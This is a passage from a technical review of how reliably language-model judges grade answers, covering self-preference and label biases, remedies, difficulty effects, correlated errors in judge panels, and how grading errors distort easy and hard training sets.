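where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs written by two other models. One answer is the target, and ρ₀ is how often the judge picks the target both times.

| Judge | Picks its own answer (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
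| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased against its own answers.

Subtracting the baseline ρ₀ corrects for judges that follow position, but it doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts each pair twice, with each answer as the target in turn, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, regardless of its preferences. A judge that favors numbered lists, and also writes them, would still get a positive β.

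The breakdown by type of task is also unreliable. The paper gives a Qwen reasoning model a β of 0.124 overall but at least 0.33 on each of three task types that together make up 86% of the questions, so the overall figure and the task-type figures can't both be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer, so it doesn't need pairs of equally good answers. On medical questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and seven still did so without a marking rubric. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce the bias.

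Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, instead found almost no self-preference when they removed style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so the judges had no model-written text to recognize. The models then judged all the selections, scoring them from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

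Labels, however, did affect the scores. A selection averaged about 4.9 when the prompt called it "your own selection" and about 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". Which model had actually made the selection made almost no difference. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect on one of their two datasets, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as theirs, even when the label was false.

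Chae and colleagues also cite a study that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality. Together, these results suggest that judges mostly respond to familiar style and to labels, and do so more when quality is hard to assess. Developers can easily remove labels, but style is harder to remove.

### When the teacher is also the judge

Lion and TAPIR, the two methods that sort instructions by score gaps, both use ChatGPT as teacher and judge. If ChatGPT scores its own answers too high, the gap between teacher and student will be too large, and too many instructions will go into the hard set.

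Suppose ChatGPT scores its own answers half a point too high. Lion counts an instruction as hard if the gap is at least 1, so an instruction with a true gap of 0.5 would qualify. TAPIR requires a gap above 2, so a true gap above 1.5 would be enough. The size of the error depends on how many instructions lie between the intended cutoff and the effective one. Swapping the order of the answers, as Lion does, doesn't help, because the teacher's answer is the judge's own in either position. If a judge underrates its own answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, the hard set is too small instead.

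A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's style, and a judge related to the model that wrote the answers may reward the style, an effect called preference leakage. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three such relationships: the judge and the model that wrote the training data can be the same model, one can be descended from the other, or they can belong to the same family. A judge may also favour models from its own family without shared training data of this kind. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, compared four Qwen-based models and found signs of favouritism in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with another model's answers.

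In a score-gap method, self-preference makes instructions look harder by raising the teacher's score, while preference leakage makes them look easier by raising the student's. Leakage should grow as the student comes to sound more like its teacher. An instruction could then move from the hard set to the easy set because the student has learned to phrase a poor answer as ChatGPT would.

The risk of a judge favouring its own answers was lower in the s1 project, because Claude, the judge, compared the Qwen models' attempts with reference solutions from the original datasets and had not written any of the answers itself.

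### Matching one answer to a reference

Comparing a student's answer with a reference removes the contest between two candidates, but some biases can still get in.

| Bias | How it could affect matching |
|---|---|
| Position | Through the order in which the prompt shows the reference and the student's answer |
| Length, tone and citations | Through the student's working, if the judge reads it |
| Claimed majority | Through phrases like "experts agree" in the student's answer |
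| Model names and labels | If the prompt identifies who wrote either answer |
| Self-preference | If the judge, or a related model, wrote the student's answer or the reference |

Showing the judge only the final answer removes most of these features. An answer such as "2 hours" has no tone or citations, but the judge also can't see the student's reasoning.

Xu and colleagues had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10. The judges saw one answer at a time, with no reference answer, and gave a score without writing any reasoning first. The researchers then added a favourable or unfavourable cue to each answer, such as a note that most reviewers had found it helpful or unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered average scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised them by at most 0.24 points, excluding two types that backfired.

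When a small Llama model was the judge, a note saying that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. A note saying that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points. Only the claim that someone had carefully revised the answer clearly raised the score, by about 0.78 points.

If a developer sorts by a fixed score, these results suggest that irrelevant cues will cause more false rejects than false accepts. The effect of giving the judge a reference answer is less clear. A judge given the answer of 1/2 hour can check the response against it, so a citation is less likely to change the verdict. But in the study of image-and-text judges, self-preference appeared both with and without references, though in most cases the reference changed its size.

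### Do warnings and self-critique help?

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that need no training. One is a warning in the prompt that names the bias. The other is self-critique, where the judge reviews its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decides again. They tested both on three judges and seven biases, with 500 examples of each bias. The table shows results for two of the judges. For position bias, it gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. For the other biases, it gives the percentage of correct choices.

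| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B: no remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claimed majority | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

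Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, with an average gain of 4.6 points across all 21. Warnings improved 13 and worsened 7, with an average gain of 3.4 points, or 1.3 without the citation test. Many of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

Citations were the only bias for which warnings worked better than self-critique with all three judges. Claude initially got 106 citation questions wrong, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude often wrote that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still described its original verdict as unbiased.

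These gains may overstate how much fairer the judges became. Yin and colleagues put citations only on wrong answers, so a judge that penalized every answer with a citation would do very well. In the October study, judges that did this performed badly when the better answer had the citation. To show that a warning makes a judge fairer, researchers would also have to test it with citations on right answers.

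The critique seems safe from self-preference. Claude's accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points depending on whether the prompt described the first verdict as its own or another model's. Asking for a critique is less reliable when the request doesn't name a bias. On the length test, a request that didn't name the bias raised Claude's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.8%, while one that did raised it to 98.6%.

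To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. A cut of that size would lower LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias from 0.31 to about 0.21, which is still a strong preference for its own answers.

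## Are judges less reliable on hard examples?

Developers often sort questions by difficulty so they can train on the hard ones. If a judge makes more mistakes as questions get harder, its verdicts are least reliable on the questions developers most want to use.

Judges without a reference get worse on hard questions, mainly because they reject more correct answers. For judges with a reference, how hard it is to compare the two answers seems to matter more than how hard the question is.

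### Solving versus comparing

A judge without a reference can grade an answer by solving the question itself and checking whether the student got the same result. Suppose it solves a multiple-choice question with k options with probability s. If its wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong options and have nothing to do with the student's mistakes, its error rates are

r = 1 − s and a = (1 − s)/(k − 1).

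| Chance that the judge solves the question | False-reject rate | False-accept rate, 3 options | False-accept rate, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 10% |

As a judge becomes less likely to solve the question itself, false rejects rise faster than false accepts. On open-ended questions, false accepts barely rise, because there are so many possible wrong answers that the judge and the student are unlikely to give the same one. But this assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. In Chandak and colleagues' entropy question, both could use the same wrong formula.

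When the judge has a reference answer, s drops out of the calculation, because the judge only has to compare two answers. The comparison is easy when the answer is a single number, even if finding that number took pages of work. It is harder when the answer is long, has many valid forms, or is a proof whose reasoning the judge has to follow.

### Hard questions without a reference

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had no reference answers on 4,444 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Fifteen models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, served as both students and judges. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the average pass rate across the models measured the question's difficulty.

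Much as in the table above, judges accepted fewer right answers as questions got harder, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that judges rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

In many of these false rejects, the judge tried to solve the question itself and failed. GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations and found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejects on hard questions. This fits a result that Zhou and colleagues cite from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), in which a judge's performance depended significantly on whether it could answer the question itself.

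Some of the other false rejects may be defensible. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as right if its final result matched the key, but they told the judges to look for any mistakes in the response, so a judge that rejected a lucky guess for bad reasoning was following its instructions. The knowledge questions had up to ten options, so a student guessing at random would be right about 10% of the time. If students get such a question right 20% of the time, lucky guesses could make up 44% of their right answers.

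The formulas also explain why judges did worse than chance on some hard reasoning questions. Random verdicts have a balanced accuracy (the average of 1 − r and 1 − a) of 0.5. A judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the one given falls below 0.5 when s is less than 1/k, meaning it solves the question less often than guessing would. This is much more likely with three options than with ten, and the reasoning set included three-option questions.

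A judge's ability to solve problems only partly explains how well it judges answers to them. On maths problems that the average model solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 0.6 and Qwen2.5-72B about 0.4. For open-ended answers, the formulas predict balanced accuracies of about 0.8 and 0.7, but both judges scored about 0.7, so the better solver was no better at judging. On the easiest problems, two judges that could solve nearly all of them still differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy.

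### Stronger students make more convincing mistakes

False accepts depended more on which model wrote the answer than on the question. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

Weak students tend to contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or stop before giving an answer. These errors became rarer as students got stronger. A strong student is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently to the wrong result, which is harder to spot. Part of the rise may come from faulty answer keys, since an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong student.

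Most of the judges in this test were not trained to reason at length, so Zhou and colleagues also tried two Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode. These models also accepted fewer right answers on hard questions and missed more errors from strong students. Unlike the other judges, they caught fewer wrong answers as questions got harder.

### Hard comparisons with a reference

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges that were given a reference answer. (An unrelated benchmark has the same name.) The standard set has 1,000 questions and 2,000 answers, and half of the answers are right. For the hard set, they had five models grade a large pool of answers against references and selected those on which the models split three to two. People then labeled a sample of these, leaving 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong.

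The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row is what a program that rejects every answer would score.

| Grader | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a trained verifier | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Hugging Face's rule-based checker | 67.0 | 76.0 |
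| Reject everything | 50.0 | 70.9 |

GPT-4o lost about 20 points on the hard set and did barely better there than it would have by rejecting every answer. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which reason before they answer, lost only 8 or 9, and the trained verifier lost less than 5. The rule-based checker improved because it tends to reject, and most of the answers in the hard set are wrong. The two columns are hard to compare because the mix of right and wrong answers differs between them.

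The table leaves out the five models used to choose the hard set, because their low scores are largely a result of how the set was chosen. When five judges split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60%. The five models averaged 60.6% when Yan and colleagues tested them on the finished set.

The hard set consists of answers on which judges disagree, not of hard questions, and the disagreement can come from the form of the answer. Judges often rejected a correct list of values because the order differed from the reference, or a correct formula because the student hadn't simplified it. On the standard set, GPT-4o correctly graded 98% of single-choice answers, 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations. An easy algebra exercise whose answer is an equation can therefore be harder to grade than an olympiad problem whose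 answer is a single number.

Chandak and colleagues provide better evidence on hard questions. They tested judges on difficult MATH problems, and even a tiny judge did well with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues saw a similar advantage on their standard set, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% with references and Qwen3-235B scored 80.2% without them. For questions with short, definite answers, a reference seems to remove most of the effect of difficulty.

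### When a reference doesn't settle the matter

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to grade by the reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The test used artificially swapped references, so the judge's own answer was presumably right in many cases. On a hard question, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and a judge that grades by it instead of a correct reference will make the same mistakes as a judge without a reference.

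References can also mislead when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs, giving it a reference answer, background knowledge or neither. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage came from the correct answers repeating it.

The same paper found a different pattern with summaries, which can be good without resembling the reference. Giving the judge a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. The evidence is thin, because the increase was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047) but not the other (p = 0.133). Still, the effect is plausible, and it matters for open-ended instructions like those in Lion and TAPIR, where a judge that treats the teacher's answer as the only right one would send good answers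 to the hard set.

### Answers of similar quality

In Lion and TAPIR, the judge compares the student's answer with the teacher's, so its hard cases are pairs of answers that are almost equally good. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a benchmark called Sage to test judges on such pairs. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy half, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard half.

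Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted, including pairs where only one verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People, on a sample of 50 questions | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The three models were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard half. People had trouble with it too, but Feng and colleagues showed the two orders to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between people. Some of the answers may be equally good, so a changed verdict is not always a serious error.

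The method of grading also matters more when the answers are close. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer separately, its scores agreed with its pairwise choices on 68.5% of pairs in the easy half and 32.5% in the hard half. For Lion, this suggests that sorting will get noisier as the student gets better at imitating its teacher, because their answers will be closer and a small score gap will mean less.

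### Do several judges help?

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and take a majority vote. If three judges each make mistakes on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 5% of answers contain a trap that fools every judge, and that each judge also makes independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still wrong on 10% of answers overall. The majority of three judges is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more judges can't bring this below 5%, because the trap fools them too.

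Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges overlap. If k judges have equally variable errors, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ, the average of their errors varies as much as the average of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

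The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a developer needs labeled examples to know which judge is best. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and its split verdicts 63.1%. Unanimity is a useful sign, but the judges seem to share mistakes, since independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together.

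The sentence test took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. Those people often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences. But the judges also shared errors on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, where the nine were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and on RewardBench, where they were equivalent to 1.99.

Judges could make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for models.

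Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured difficulty by smaller models' errors instead, and the correlation between leading models on RewardBench hardly changed. The questions that are hard for smaller models may not be the same ones that are hard for leading models, so neither test rules out the explanation.

Hossain and colleagues also found that better judges shared more of their errors. The table shows their results on 400 RewardBench pairs.

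| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding small models to six leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A panel with a high count of "independent judges" is therefore not necessarily accurate.

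Mixing different kinds of grader may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a decision model and three LLM judges on HealthBench, which grades health advice against written criteria. The judges repeated 55.8% of the decision model's wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance.

Panels of judges also did little to improve consistency on close comparisons. In Sage, inconsistency on the hard half was 24.5% for a panel of three strong models, compared with 25.0% for its best member. A weaker panel reduced inconsistency from 41.5% to 40.0%.

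None of these panels matched answers to references, a task in which shared errors may be less common. VerifyBench's hard set can't show how common they are in that task, because Yan and colleagues kept only answers on which the five judges disagreed and so left out any answer that all five misjudged.

### Will better models fix this?

Many of the judges in these studies are old models. Newer models can solve far more questions, so the set that a good judge can't solve keeps shrinking. The best newer models did far better than GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

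This may be enough for a small student. Reliability depends on whether a question is hard for the judge, and a leading model can solve nearly all the grade-school problems that a small Qwen model gets wrong. Weak students' mistakes are also easier to catch. Sorting therefore works best when a strong judge grades a weak student, even without a reference answer.

The problem returns when the student is a leading model. The questions worth sorting are then at the edge of what any model can do, and the judge may be no better than the student. Some methods use a few trusted labels to correct the bias in a large number of judge verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This result applies to measuring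 a model's overall performance, which is less demanding than sorting individual questions.

A judge could also become less reliable during a single training run, as the student's mistakes grow more convincing. Zhou and colleagues compared different students but did not follow one as it improved. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether tests on fixed answers understate this problem in reinforcement learning.

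A reference answer would help in both cases, but the hardest questions are the least likely to have a reliable one. If the teacher writes the reference answers, its mistakes end up in the answer key.

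## What do grading errors do to the easy and hard sets?

A judge can agree with people on almost nine answers in ten and still fill more than a quarter of the hard set with questions that the student got right. The numbers come from *Beyond Case Law*, by Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), who are not the Chae team that studied labels. Their questions about Korean fire-safety law came from a government petition portal, and the National Fire Agency's official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o both answered the questions and judged the answers. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's answers, with a kappa of 0.88 between them. The table gives percentages of all answers.

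| | People say correct | People say incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts (easy set)** | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| **Judge rejects (hard set)** | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| **Total** | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. The false-reject rate r is 10.8/72.0 = 15%, and the false-accept rate a is 0.9/28.0 = 3.2%. If a developer sorted the questions by these verdicts, the hard set would contain 37.9% of them, though the student failed only 28%. The student would have answered 10.8/37.9 = 28% of the questions in the hard set correctly. In the easy set, only 1.4% of the answers would be wrong.

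The paper doesn't report how many answers were rated. The false-accept rate is the less reliable of the two rates because it depends on a cell containing less than 1% of the answers.

### Better students get dirtier hard sets

The contamination depends on the student as well as the judge. If the student answers a share p of the questions correctly, the share of the hard set that it actually got right is

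rp / (rp + (1 − a)(1 − p)).

The next table keeps the legal judge's error rates and changes only the student.

| Student's accuracy | Size of the hard set | Right answers in the hard set | Wrong answers in the easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 13% |
| 50% | 56% | 13% | 4% |
| 72% | 38% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 23% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 19% | 75% | 0.2% |

Once the student's accuracy passes about 87%, most of its hard set is false rejects. Even a perfect student would have 15% of the questions in its hard set. A developer who sorts again after each round of training could see the hard set stop shrinking and conclude that the student has reached its limit, when most of the remaining questions are there because of the judge's mistakes.

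A real grader's error rates won't stay fixed as the student improves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept a larger share of strong students' mistakes than of weak students' mistakes. This would remove real failures from the hard set, so right answers would make up an even larger share of it.

### What happens to pass rates?

Sampling several answers protects against a student's lucky guesses and careless slips, but the grader can still get each answer wrong. It accepts a right answer with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected observed pass rate is

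(1 − r)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − r)p,

where p is now the student's true pass rate on one question. With a = 5% and r = 10%, this is 0.05 + 0.85p. A question that the student never solves has an expected pass rate of 5%, and one that it always solves has 90%.

Suppose the student answers each question 16 times and the grader's errors are independent. The table shows how often the 16 verdicts include both accepts and rejects.

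| True pass rate | Expected observed rate | Mixed verdicts with a perfect grader | Mixed verdicts with this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 81% | 96% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 81% |

Suppose the student answers each question 16 times, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, with independent errors. A question that the student never solves then has a 56% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and one that it always solves has an 81.5% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A rule that keeps every question with mixed verdicts would therefore keep most of the never-solved and always-solved questions it should exclude.

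A narrower band works much better against independent errors. If the developer keeps only questions with 4 to 12 acceptances, fewer than 1% of the never-solved questions and about 7% of the always-solved ones remain. The developer can also average over many questions and invert the formula to estimate the student's true accuracy, but that doesn't identify which questions are in the wrong set.

Errors often repeat, though. A checker that can't match 0.5 with 1/2 will reject 0.5 every time. In the extreme case, the grader accepts every wrong answer on 5% of questions and rejects every right answer on 10%. The expected pass rates are the same as before, but the results for individual questions are very different. Of the questions the student never solves, 95% have no answers accepted and 5% have all 16 accepted. Of those it always solves, 90% have all 16 accepted and 10% have none. Far fewer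 questions have misleading results, but the misleading results look certain, and neither a narrower band nor more samples will reveal the mistake.

Real graders' errors on the same question are partly correlated. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) collected eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 maths questions and graded them with rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors on the same question was 0.53. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, eight answers give as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. At the same correlation, 16 answers would give only as much as 1.8.

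Errors were most correlated across attempts when the answer was a square root (0.69), an interval (0.66) or a large number (0.66). They were almost uncorrelated for answers with units or percent signs, perhaps because the student writes the unit in some attempts and omits it in others. Xin warns that some of the overall correlation may come from how hard each question is for the student. A false reject requires a right answer, so a question can produce up to eight if the student always solves it, but none if the student always fails.

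Tasks whose correct answers are repeatedly rejected can make up most of a hard set. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks graded by hidden tests. Some of the tests reject correct fixes, for instance because they call a private function that the task description never mentions. Two leading models flagged suspicious tests, and the researchers counted a flag only if a model ran the test on a reasonable alternative fix and the test rejected it.

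A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Models classified alternative fixes as reasonable or not, so the exact percentages are debatable, but another team's human labels show a similar contrast (61% against 21%). On one task, adding a sentence to the description raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight.

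Throwing out the never-solved tasks doesn't remove all the faulty tests. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved, 97 of the 512 tasks in the set still had a faulty test. There were also errors in the opposite direction. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong, and such fixes were common at every pass rate.

### Wrong reference answers

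If the teacher writes the references, even a perfect judge will reject a right student whenever the teacher made a mistake. Suppose a share w of the references are wrong, and the grader treats a right answer compared with a wrong reference like any other mismatch. The false-reject rate rises from r to

(1 − w)r + w(1 − a) = r + w(1 − a − r).

With a = 5%, r = 10% and w = 20%, it rises from 10% to 27%. A perfect judge would only bring it down to 20%.

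Wrong references cause fewer false accepts, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the reference. But a student trained on the teacher's answers may well have learned that mistake. The judge then accepts the student's answer, and the question goes into the easy set even though neither model can solve it.

In Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 project, Claude accepted only 53.6% of the solutions that Gemini, the teacher model, wrote for the final thousand questions. If those solutions had been the references, w could have been as high as 46.4%.

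The share accepted is probably much lower for the 616 questions that came through the difficulty filter. The researchers had picked the other 384 partly because Gemini's solutions to them were correct. If Claude accepted all 384 again, it accepted only 536 − 384 = 152 of the 616, or 25%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the final grading used a newer Claude, which may have rejected some of the 384. A filter that selects questions because two models failed them also selects questions the teacher is likely to fail. When DeepSeek's R1 model later wrote new solutions to the same thousand questions, the grader accepted 63.0%.

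Answer keys written by people have mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are defective. In another study they cite, researchers tried to build a set of wrong labels from a model's rejected answers, but 16.4% of those answers were correct.

When many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong according to the key. One is about a figure that the dataset doesn't include. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No clinician reviewed these questions, so the models may all have been wrong.

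### Do judges accept too much or too little?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. The judge in the legal study, by contrast, rejected 15% of right answers and accepted only 3.2% of wrong ones.

According to the survey, the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. In the legal study, the judge's instructions were to accept an answer only if it was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. An answer with several parts can differ from the official reply in many ways and still be right. Chae and colleagues found that most false rejects occurred when the official reply was short and the judge penalized GPT-4o for adding detail.

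Someone asked whether smoke or heat detectors could be left out anywhere on a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply was that the ramp might be exempt under a rule for barns and other draughty places, and that the local fire station should advise on the details. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt places, including draughty ones. The human graders accepted this answer, but the judge rejected it. The rejection is defensible because a list of exemptions doesn't settle whether this ramp qualifies. Some of the judge's "errors" may therefore come from using a stricter standard than the human graders.

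The direction of the errors also depends on whether the judge has a reference answer. Without one, the leading judges in Chandak and colleagues' tests mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, though on hard questions judges without a reference also reject many right answers.

A grader's measured error rate also depends on the kind of wrong answers in the test. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, but the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a student's real mistakes. Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. When the reply was just a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought process:", Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. If a weak student stops after its opening line, a judge that accepts the reply could cause the question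 to be counted as easy for that student.

A grader can put more errors in the hard set than in the easy set even if its false-accept rate is higher than its false-reject rate. The model-based grader from an earlier section accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a student gets 90 of 100 questions right, this grader will put about 3 wrong answers in the easy set and about 15 right answers in the hard set, because the false-reject rate applies to nine times as many answers. The hard set will then have about 21 questions, more than two thirds of which the student can already answer.

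### Removing suspect questions

Some developers try to remove badly graded questions before training. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes how its researchers cut 699,000 maths problems to 38,000. Checks on format, which also removed proofs and problems with several parts, left 501,000. The rest of the reduction came from sorting by difficulty:

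1. Mistral Large 2, an older model, attempted each problem 16 times. The researchers dropped the problems that it never solved and those that it solved most of the time.
2. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems.
3. This stronger model attempted the entire original set, again 16 times per problem. The researchers dropped the easiest problems and those that it still couldn't solve.
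4. They also dropped problems on which most of the 16 attempts gave the same final answer but the reference answer was different.

Going back to the original set allowed problems that had been too hard for Mistral Large 2 to be reconsidered, but this doesn't recover every solvable problem. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) warns that treating a model's zero successes as proof of difficulty discards some problems that the model can solve.

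The consensus rule in step 4 catches problems that a pass-rate band would miss. Suppose the reference answer is 15, and out of 16 attempts, ten give 12, two give 15 and the rest are scattered. With an observed pass rate of 2/16, the problem looks usefully hard, but the correct answer may well be 12. The consensus rule can also catch repeated false rejects, where the rule-based checker fails to recognize that the majority's answer is equivalent to the reference.

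The drawback is that a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. A consensus rule is therefore most likely to delete a sound problem when it is hard. *Magistral* doesn't report how many problems this rule removed or how many of them had wrong reference answers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a wider set of checks. The researchers started with more than a million maths and science questions, using a rule-based checker for maths and a judge for science. They removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because a wrong reference answer is a likely explanation. But this can also happen by chance. If a strong model solves a question 60% of the time and a weak one 40%, the weak model will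 still score higher in 17% of comparisons with four attempts each.

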